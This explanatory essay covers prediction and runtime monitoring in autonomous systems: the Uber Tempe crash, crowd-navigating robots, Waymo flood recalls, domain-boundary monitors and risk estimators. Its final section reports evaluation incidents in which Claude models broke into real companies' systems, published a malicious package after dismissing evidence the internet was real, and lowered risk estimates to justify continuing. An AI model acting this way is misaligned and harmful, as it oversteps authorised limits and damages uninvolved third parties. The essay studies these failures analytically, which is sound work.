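On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a detailed timeline from the car's data. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

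| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
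| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle normally would.

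Uber's software had a general category, "other", for unidentified objects, but it treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. For such a category to work, the system has to predict an object's movement without identifying it.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for jaywalking. It could still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Failing to allow for jaywalking was a serious omission because it is common. In the Aachen recordings, Certad and colleagues counted 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car where there was no crosswalk.

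The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had built in this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard and find another path, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

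By the time the delay ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision. The design did not permit full braking merely to make an impact less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The wrong predictions probably mattered more than the delay. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency. Braking then without the delay would have reduced the speed of the impact but probably not stopped the car in time.

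The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only reduce the severity of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is plausible, but Uber was assessing its own system on a crash whose details it already knew.

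### The freezing robot

A robot can also fail by predicting that people will keep walking exactly as they are. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe how, once a crowded environment becomes complex enough, many robots' planners rate every path forward as unsafe, and the robots stand still or make unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot freezing in a crowd has little to do with its forecasts of individual people or the uncertainty in those forecasts. They reject the seemingly obvious explanation that the further ahead the robot forecasts, the wider the area in which each person might be, until these areas cover the whole floor. If that explanation were right, better forecasts should solve the problem.

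A robot 60 centimetres wide might meet four people walking towards it side by side in a corridor, 40 centimetres apart. Even if it perfectly predicts where they would walk in its absence, it will find no gap wide enough to pass through. But two of them would probably each move 15 centimetres aside for the robot, leaving a gap of 70 centimetres. The robot stays still because its model leaves out their readiness to make room. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) observes that a usable path typically exists when a robot freezes.

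This mistake follows from a common design. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every robot that researchers tested among people before 2010 first predicted where they would go and then chose its own path. Trautman and his colleagues developed an alternative, interacting Gaussian processes, which predicts the paths of the people and the robot together. It starts with a separate probability distribution over whole paths for the robot, $p(f_R)$, and for each person, $p(f_i)$. It then multiplies them by an interaction factor $\psi$, which is close to zero when any two paths come too near each other:

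$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n) \propto \psi(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n)\; p(f_R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i)$$

Combinations in which the four people walk straight on and the robot drives between them have almost no probability, but those in which two people move slightly aside remain fairly probable, because people often adjust their direction a little. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

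In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended the model to people with several possible destinations and tested how cooperation affects navigation. They completed 488 runs with a robot in dense crowds and regard the results as validating the cooperative model. This is a substantial test among real people, though the model's developers ran it themselves. It also provides little evidence about faster machines, because a slow robot can stop within a few centimetres if someone fails to move aside, but a car needs much more room.

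### Drivers who react

Cars can also freeze. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, told the Berkeley Scientific Journal that a car that treats other drivers as obstacles will merge only if there is a big enough gap, and may get stuck at an intersection because people keep coming. Human drivers negotiate. A driver who wants to change lanes edges towards the next lane, and the driver behind slows down to make room.

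Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made this response part of the car's plan. Their model predicts the next state of the road from the present state $x$, the car's action $u_R$ and the human driver's action $u_H$. They modelled the driver as approximately maximising a reward, $R_H$, which is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the road (Sadigh, 2020, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*). They estimated the weights from how people drive in a simulator.

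The model allows for drivers who do not always choose the best action:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R) \propto \exp\big(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)\big)$$

If the only options are braking and keeping the same speed, and braking has a reward two units higher, the driver will brake with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. To plan quickly, the car uses only the driver's best response to each of its possible actions, written $u_H^*(x, u_R)$, and chooses the action that gives the highest reward of its own:

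$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

In a lane change, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind. A car with the reaction model predicts that the driver will brake, so it merges in front. The calculation also produced behaviour that nobody had programmed as a signal. At an intersection, the car reversed slightly to get a human driver to go first. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third. Sadigh and colleagues report that, in a user study, the car could change people's driving as it had planned.

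Blocking two lanes shows why a model that predicts people's reactions needs restrictions. A car with such a model can choose actions that make other drivers react in ways that serve its goal, and these actions will score well unless the car's reward penalises the inconvenience and risk to those drivers.

The method also depends on the driver noticing the car and responding as predicted. A driver looking at a phone might not brake at all, despite the 88% figure. In Sadigh's account, the car does not merge if it senses that the driver is distracted. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also let the car test a driver's attention or driving style, for example by inching forward at an intersection and watching the response. They found that this worked significantly better than passive observation.

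The test has to be safe even if the driver does not respond, and bounds on what the driver might do help to check this. The car can edge towards the next lane because it predicts that the driver will brake, as long as it can still move back without a collision if the driver keeps the same speed.

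## Noticing that conditions are no longer safe

All the models described so far depend on conditions that their designers assumed. A following distance calculated for a wet road, for example, is too short once the road has flooded. An autonomous system therefore also needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the assumed conditions still hold. If the monitor misses a change, the system carries on with a plan made for different circumstances.

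### A robotaxi in floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water carried it into a creek (Ferrell, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, 2026). Ten days later Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the US road-safety regulator found that on faster roads the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water".

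The software had probably detected something unusual about the road, since it slowed the cars. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) explains that Waymo had designed the cars to slow down for possible flooding but not necessarily to stop. Some earlier versions had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles, and SFist guesses that the newer behaviour was an overcorrection. Puddles and floods are hard to tell apart because a camera shows the surface of the water, but the danger depends on its depth and current.

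Waymo responded by keeping its cars out of areas where flash floods might occur during heavy rain. The cars then do not have to recognise a flood, but this works only if Waymo predicts the right areas. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The recall had concerned faster roads, so this may have been a different fault.

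### Recognising the edge of the domain

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a flash flood that puts a car outside its operational design domain before the car can avoid it. A system can also leave its domain because it detects the boundary too late or not at all, or because its designers defined the boundary vaguely. Even after detecting that it is outside, it may carry on because switching out of autonomous operation takes time, or because nobody is available to take over and carrying on is the safest option left.

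The boundary between safe and unsafe conditions can be vague. For example, a farm robot might be able to work safely in rain but not in snow. If the temperature drops during heavy rain, the rain can turn to sleet and then to snow. The robot cannot detect when it has left its safe operating domain, and a better sensor would not help until the designers decide whether sleet counts as snow.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to check boundary recognition in at least four cases: when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters the domain. In each case the system can get the timing wrong, detect a boundary that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long or not long enough. For the farm robot, these errors might have the following results.

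| Error | As rain turns to snow | As snow turns to rain |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Stops in rain it could handle | Resumes while snow is still falling |
| Too late | Works in snow for a while | Stands idle in rain |
| Mistaken recognition | Takes hail for snow and stops | Takes a pause in the snow for the end of it |
| Missed boundary | Keeps working in snow | Never resumes |
| Verdict held too briefly | Resumes after one warmer reading | Stops again after one colder reading |
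| Verdict held too long | Stays stopped after the snow has passed | Keeps working when the snow returns |

The obvious dangers are that a system notices too late that conditions have become unsafe, or decides too early that they are safe again. But giving up control too early can also cause harm if a person has to take over. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that steers itself in wide channels and hands control to its crew in narrow ones. If it hands over while the channel is still wide, the crew may not be ready.

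Some domains have gaps. A system that finds tumours in medical images might have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. If its software checked only the lowest and highest permitted ages, it would accept a patient of 55. Limits can also depend on one another. In another example, a car may drive in fog only by day, with at least 10 metres of visibility and at less than 60 miles per hour. At just under that speed, a car covers 10 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a real domain would have to lower the speed limit as visibility fell.

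A boundary can also appear on a road that was inside the domain an hour earlier. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a car that can drive itself only on motorways. After an accident, lane closures send traffic onto a minor road, and the car has to recognise that the diversion takes it out of its domain. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a similar problem on real roads, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

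### Proxies, margins and rapid switching

Sometimes a system has no sensor for the condition that matters and has to measure a related quantity, or proxy, instead. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car may drive only up to a certain intensity of rain, and it has a rain sensor that controls its wipers. The designers treat the wipers' switch to their fastest setting as the boundary of the car's domain. They consider this acceptable because the switch happens at a lower intensity than the limit, so the domain check should trigger early rather than late. Spray from a lorry might still cause a false alarm when it is not raining, and a blocked sensor would disable both the wipers and the domain check.

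Designers can also simplify a boundary and add a safety margin. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in steady winds below 15 kilometres per hour with gusts of up to 20, but uses a single wind speed limit of 12. This is easier to check, but gusts can still reach 25 when the steady wind is 12. The simpler rule is safe only if gusts where the drone flies rarely exceed the steady wind by more than two-thirds.

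Near a boundary, small fluctuations can make a system switch repeatedly between classifying conditions as inside and outside its domain. Suppose the farm robot's designers use precipitation below 2°C as a proxy for snow. Successive readings of 2.3, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.9 degrees would change the classification five times. The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to set a different threshold for returning. If the robot leaves its domain below 2 degrees and re-enters only above 4, the same readings produce one change. The drawback is that, once it has left, the robot will also stand idle in rain at 3 degrees. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing the thresholds towards leaving early, or keeping the system in the "outside" state for a minimum time.

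### What a monitor has to specify

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists what designers should decide for each condition they monitor. The example below applies this list to the farm robot, with invented figures.

| What designers decide | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | Whatever is falling is rain |
| The signal and how often it updates | Temperature and precipitation, every 10 seconds |
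| The rule for when the assumption fails | Something is falling and it is colder than 2°C |
| The response and its deadline | Stop work and leave sloping ground within five minutes |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The farmer checks the ground before work resumes |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a system must detect a problem while it can still respond safely. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. If it needs one second to confirm that there is deep water ahead and half a second to apply the brakes, it travels another 30 metres first. It therefore has to detect the water from at least 80 metres away, so a sensor that identifies water perfectly but only within 60 metres is not good enough at this speed. Handing over to a person takes much longer. Hawkins and colleagues cite a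 case in which a driver took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control. At 20 metres per second, a car would cover about 700 metres in that time.

Monitors can also fail because they cover too few conditions, use old data or have the wrong thresholds. A monitor on a remote server stops working when the connection is lost, so the survey recommends running the most important protections on the machine itself.

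A monitor can also produce more alerts than people can handle. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled in traffic. SFist reports that the cars all sent requests to the control centre at once to confirm how to cross junctions without working traffic lights, and that Waymo blamed an overwhelmed crew of human monitors. A company that plans its staffing from the average number of requests will have too few people when a single cause triggers hundreds of requests at once.

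### Changes too slow to notice

A threshold on each reading is good at catching sudden changes but can miss a slow decline. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists signs that a robot's safety margin may be shrinking before anything has failed, including repeated replanning, weaker grasps, more frequent interventions and tasks that take longer.

A monitor can detect a small but lasting change by adding up the deviations. Suppose a delivery robot normally takes 100 seconds to travel along a corridor, and an alarm sounds if a trip takes more than 115. A worn wheel increases the time to 104 seconds, which never triggers the alarm. A cumulative-sum monitor might add each trip's excess over 102 seconds to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and sound the alarm when the total passes 20. Each slow trip adds 2, so the alarm sounds on the eleventh slow trip.

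Drift in the monitor's own sensor is harder to detect. If the farm robot's thermometer drifts until it reads 1.5 degrees too high, the robot will measure 2.5 degrees when the air is at 1 degree, and keep working in the snow. The reading won't look wrong, but the robot could discover the error by comparing its thermometer with a second one or with a weather station, although two thermometers of the same type and age may drift together. Hawkins and colleagues recommend working within a smaller domain to allow for ageing sensors, which helps only while the drift is smaller than the margin.

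### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Thresholds on rain or temperature cover only conditions that somebody anticipated. Engineers therefore also use out-of-distribution detectors, which estimate how much an input differs from a neural network's training data.

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector of unfamiliar scenes for a simulated car. The detector uses a separate network, trained on 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes, to compress and reconstruct each image. The network reconstructs familiar scenes well, so a large error suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. The detector compares this error with the errors for a set of familiar images. If only 3% of those images had an error at least as large, the new image gets a value $p$ of 0.03.

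A single odd image is weak evidence, so the detector combines the values of $p$ over time. A standard method multiplies a running score by $\tfrac{1}{2}p^{-1/2}$ for each image. A $p$ of 0.03 multiplies the score by 2.9, and a $p$ of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. Five images in a row at 0.03 raise the score about 200-fold, while a run of ordinary images tends to lower it. However, successive video frames are very similar, so a single unusual object, such as a billboard, may cause all five low values.

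The car may drive past the billboard without difficulty even though it is an unfamiliar input. Familiar inputs can also be unsafe. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a recent object detector on a large set of road photographs. In clear daytime scenes, which are about as familiar as driving scenes can be, it missed 1,484 of 4,242 labelled people, or 35%. The count includes people nowhere near the car's path, so it does not mean a car would hit a third of pedestrians. But an alarm for unfamiliar scenes would probably not have gone off for most of these misses.

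Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023) that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the network's wrong outputs, because good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. This is a better test, but it is harder to run during operation, when nobody has labelled the correct answers.

### Why most alarms can be false

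Even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the change it looks for is rare. Suppose it examines the sensor data in one-second windows. It catches 95% of dangerous changes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the windows without one, and a change occurs in 1 window in 1,000. In 100,000 windows there will be 100 changes, of which the monitor catches 95. It will also give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 windows. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore:

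$$\Pr(\text{change}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%$$

The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a dangerous change from 0.1% to almost 9%. That may be enough to justify slowing down but not an emergency stop, depending on how much harm each mistake would do. A car that braked hard for every false alarm, at 36 an hour, would endanger the traffic behind it.

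If the errors were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would greatly reduce false alarms. The monitor would catch about 90% of changes that lasted for both windows and give a false alarm in only 1 pair of windows in 10,000, so about 90% of its double alarms would be real. Waiting would also delay the response by a second, as Uber's braking delay did in Tempe. As with repeated looks at a glass door, the errors may also share a cause, such as low sun dazzling the camera.

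Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Hartsell and colleagues report an F1 score of 98% for their detector on unusually bright scenes. An F1 score combines the share of real changes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The second share depends on how common the change was in the test. If half the test images had been bright and both shares were 98%, the detector would have given false alarms on 2% of normal images. If the same detector were used where one scene in 1,000 was bright, about 5% of its alarms would be real.

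### From an alarm to a new risk estimate

An alarm signals that something has changed, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the situation has become. ReSonAte, a system built by Hartsell and colleagues, calculates this from a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and the possible consequences on the right. Barriers between them may stop a threat from causing the loss of control, or the loss of control from causing the consequences.

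For the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. If the network fails, the car approaches an obstacle too fast. The second barrier is emergency braking triggered by radar, and if this fails too, there is a collision. With threats arriving at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and barriers that succeed with probability $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, the collision rate is:

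$$R = \big[\,r_1(1-b_1) + r_2(1-b_2)\,\big](1-b_3)$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the network's chances of coping with pedestrians and vehicles, and $b_3$ is the chance that emergency braking works. ReSonAte changes these probabilities during the drive. A high score from the detector of unfamiliar scenes or a blurred or blocked camera lowers $b_1$ and $b_2$. Heavy rain lowers $b_3$ because it makes the radar noisier.

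For example, obstacles might appear twice a minute, and the network might avoid 95% of them and the brakes 80% of the rest. The collision rate is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02 a minute. If glare reduces the network's success rate to 60%, the collision rate rises eightfold to 0.16 a minute. A designer can set a limit above which the car has to change what it is doing.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated how each condition affects the barriers by simulating several hundred scenes in which only one kind of threat could occur. They then compared the predictions with the collisions in 608 further simulated runs. The actual collisions were more probable under ReSonAte's changing estimates than under a fixed rate, even though the researchers had set that rate in hindsight from the true average. They report the advantage as a likelihood ratio of 30.9, but this figure is the difference between two log-likelihoods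 (−709.8 and −740.7). It means that each run's outcome was about 5% more probable on average under the changing estimates. This is strong evidence that the risk varied with the conditions, but ReSonAte's estimates for single runs were rough, and it tended to overestimate when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

The simulated car also crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, which made collisions easy to study. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a more refined car would seldom crash in random simulation. Another weakness is that the calculation assumes barriers do not share causes of failure. In the example without glare, both barriers fail in 1% of encounters. A shared power fault that disabled both in another 1% would double the collision rate without appearing in the calculation.

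The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its data lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels almost 4 metres further in each cycle.

### How well is each situation tested?

ReSonAte needs to know how well a component works in each condition, and for rare conditions there may be almost no data. CUBICS makes this shortage visible. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, it estimates the success rate $E$ and the uncertainty $u$ as:

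$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

When Herd and colleagues counted all 24,650 labelled people, the detector found 65% of them. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, which gives an estimated detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083. The uncertainty for the combined figure is 0.0001. A car that relied on the combined figure would badly overestimate its ability to detect people in such fog.

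Herd and colleagues count this situation among those where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. That seems too generous, because even if the 22 observations were independent, the true success rate would probably lie between 10% and 43%, well below the overall average. Several of the people may have been in the same photograph, which would widen the range. The formula's estimates are tentative when there is even less data. For example, the test set contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a success rate of 33% rather than zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

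The method works only if the system identifies its situation correctly. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation between the possibilities, so a failure might count as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Confident mistakes about the situation do more damage. If the system wrongly assigned just 1% of the clear daytime observations to fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated success rate in that fog would rise from 25% to 51%. The calculated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03, making the less accurate estimate look better supported. Herd and colleagues conclude more mildly from their own tests that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations. They tested CUBICS on stored images and simulated data, so they have not yet shown that it can warn a moving vehicle in time.

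Estimates based on long records also respond slowly to sudden deterioration. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests. If it then missed ten cones in a row, adding them to the record would lower its estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Their method therefore raises confidence gradually while results are good, but cuts it at once when the share of missed cones exceeds a limit. This is a sensible precaution, though it sacrifices some statistical accuracy. In their simulation, however, the monitor is given the position of every cone. A car on a real road would not have this information, so it would need indirect evidence of missed cones, such as a disagreement between its camera and its LiDAR.

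### Changing the controller outside the domain

When the estimated risk is too high, a system usually needs a different plan. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, a method that changes the controller during operation and checks the new version mathematically before using it.

One example is an autonomous ship sailing among two types of crewed vessel. Each situation combines the density of each type (none, low or high) with whether the shortest time to a collision is short or long, which makes 18 possible situations. Tests before deployment provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations. If the ship detects that the probabilities of moving between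 situations have changed, perhaps because other vessels are moving faster than expected, SAVE repeats the calculation. If the probability of failure exceeds a limit, SAVE marks the most dangerous situation as one to avoid and recalculates, continuing until the probability is acceptable or it has excluded too many situations.

Vázquez and colleagues tried this on 20 simulated variants in which random disturbances made the fixed controller violate at least one limit. SAVE found a controller that met the limits in 14 of them. But the limits were extremely loose. The probability of a near collision within 50 situations had to be below 95%, and the probability of having too little time to react had to be below 99%. The experiment shows that SAVE can find a controller that meets a stated limit, but does not yet show whether it can do so for limits that a shipping company or regulator would accept.

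The guarantee also depends on how SAVE avoids a dangerous situation. In the model, it removes every path out of that situation, including the path to a collision, so a ship that gets there stays there safely. In the simulated case, this represents an emergency stop. But a real ship takes time to stop and may still drift into another vessel, and the model checker cannot detect this if the model leaves it out.

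SAVE can respond to new probabilities, but only among the situations its designers defined. Faster vessels still fit one of the 18 combinations, but drifting ice fits none of them, so unless something else on board recognises the ice, the ship will calculate its risk as if it were in open water.

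## When a language-model agent is wrong about where it is acting

A language-model agent learns about its environment mostly from text, including its instructions, its tool descriptions and the output of its tools. It usually has no instrument comparable to a ship's radar, which detects other vessels whether or not the ship's designers expected them. Suppose a tool description states that a delete command works on a practice copy of a database, but someone has since connected the tool to the live one. The false statement enters the agent's belief state, and nothing corrects it because the command returns the same confirmation in either case.

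An agent that verified every sentence of its instructions would get little done, so it is reasonable for it to start by believing them. But it should change its mind when the evidence conflicts with them. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, and then comes across a sign that is always present in a real setting and present in one simulation in five. By Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\text{real}\mid\text{sign}) = \frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 21\%$$

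A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 57%, and a third to 87%. But if the agent assumes that a good simulation would include every such sign, the 0.2 becomes 1 and the probability stays at 5% however many signs it finds.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs of Claude, its family of language models, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved three models and six runs, about 1 run in 23,500. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Those agents were probably not mistaken about where they were acting,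 since they broke out of an isolated test environment and, according to Willison (2026), were trying to get the solutions to their test.

Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system and retrieving secret information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had left the environment connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the secret.

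| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Considered that the internet might be real, decided it was simulated, and carried on |
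| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 came close to the right answer, writing in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the genuine security certificates came from authorities it did not recognise. It also took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment, although the date was correct. When automated security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 treated them as part of the exercise.

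Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. A longer investigation, which Anthropic published in September, supported this caution. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run many times from the point where the model had recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

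### How the models handled the evidence

In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning as a fair account of what they believed, but by September it regretted this. Its researchers had shown separate copies of the model each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions.

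This gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the statement that they were in a simulation. Anyone who has read it should need stronger evidence that the environment is real. Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts are more informative because they keep the false statement and change only what the model finds afterwards. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

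A single line explicitly stating that the server was live and not a replica stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, the model still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The position of a warning in the text also affected how Mythos 5 responded, although under Bayes' rule the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. When the researchers inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. An operator who states the limits of a task once, at the start of a run of ten hours or more, should therefore not expect the statement to remain as effective throughout.

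Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually recognised that the company was real but wrongly believed it was allowed to access the company's system. When the researchers interrupted replays of its run and asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also claimed to be authorised to access the system 75% of the time, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

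The internal model took the question of realism more seriously. It tested whether the internet was real and deliberated at length, then concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time counted 66%.

### When a check is worth its cost

During the replays, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%, although it had written that it would not take the step if the target were real. An agent in this position can decide what to do without settling whether it is in a simulation, by comparing the effort of finding out with the harm it might do.

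Suppose the harm would be 100 units if the setting is real and nothing if it is simulated, and a reliable check costs 1 unit. Going ahead without a check has an expected harm of:

$$0.05 \times 100 = 5$$

The agent should therefore check, even though it is 95% sure that it will find nothing wrong. With these figures, a reliable check is worthwhile whenever the probability that the setting is real is above 1%. When the researcher asked why it was continuing, Mythos 5 called its 5% estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 to 2% or less, but even at 2% it should have checked.

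Checks can miss real settings. If a check detects a real setting with probability $d$, it prevents an expected harm of $5d$ units, so $d$ must exceed 20% for the check to be worth 1 unit. False alarms raise this threshold. If the check wrongly indicates a real setting in 10% of simulations, and the agent then abandons a task worth 20 units, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.9 units, so $d$ must be at least 58%.

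The argument fails if no check is possible. In a well-made replica, every test an agent can run may give the same result as in the real setting, and there may be nobody to ask. The agent then has to choose between going ahead and giving up the task. A check can also be harmful. If the only way to find out whether a stranger's server is real is to break into it, the agent does the damage by checking.

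A check is also useless if the agent misreads the result. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so it drew the right conclusion from its tests at most 25% of the time. With the figures above, a check with that success rate would prevent at most 1.25 units of expected harm, barely more than the loss from running the check, before counting any false alarms.

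Another weakness is that the agent estimates the probability itself. If it puts the chance of a real setting at 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.5 units and the calculation favours skipping the check. An agent inclined to carry on can get the result it wants by adjusting this number, as Mythos 5 may have done when it lowered its estimate. Designers could avoid this by requiring a check before certain actions, such as publishing software or using someone else's password, whatever probability the agent gives.

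The agent also needs to be able to act on what it finds. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer do the task, and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried seven more times to give up, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. When the researchers gave the internal model a working way to end the task without penalty, it used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

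### Suspecting a test

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test without anyone suggesting it, so it matters how well models can tell the two apart.

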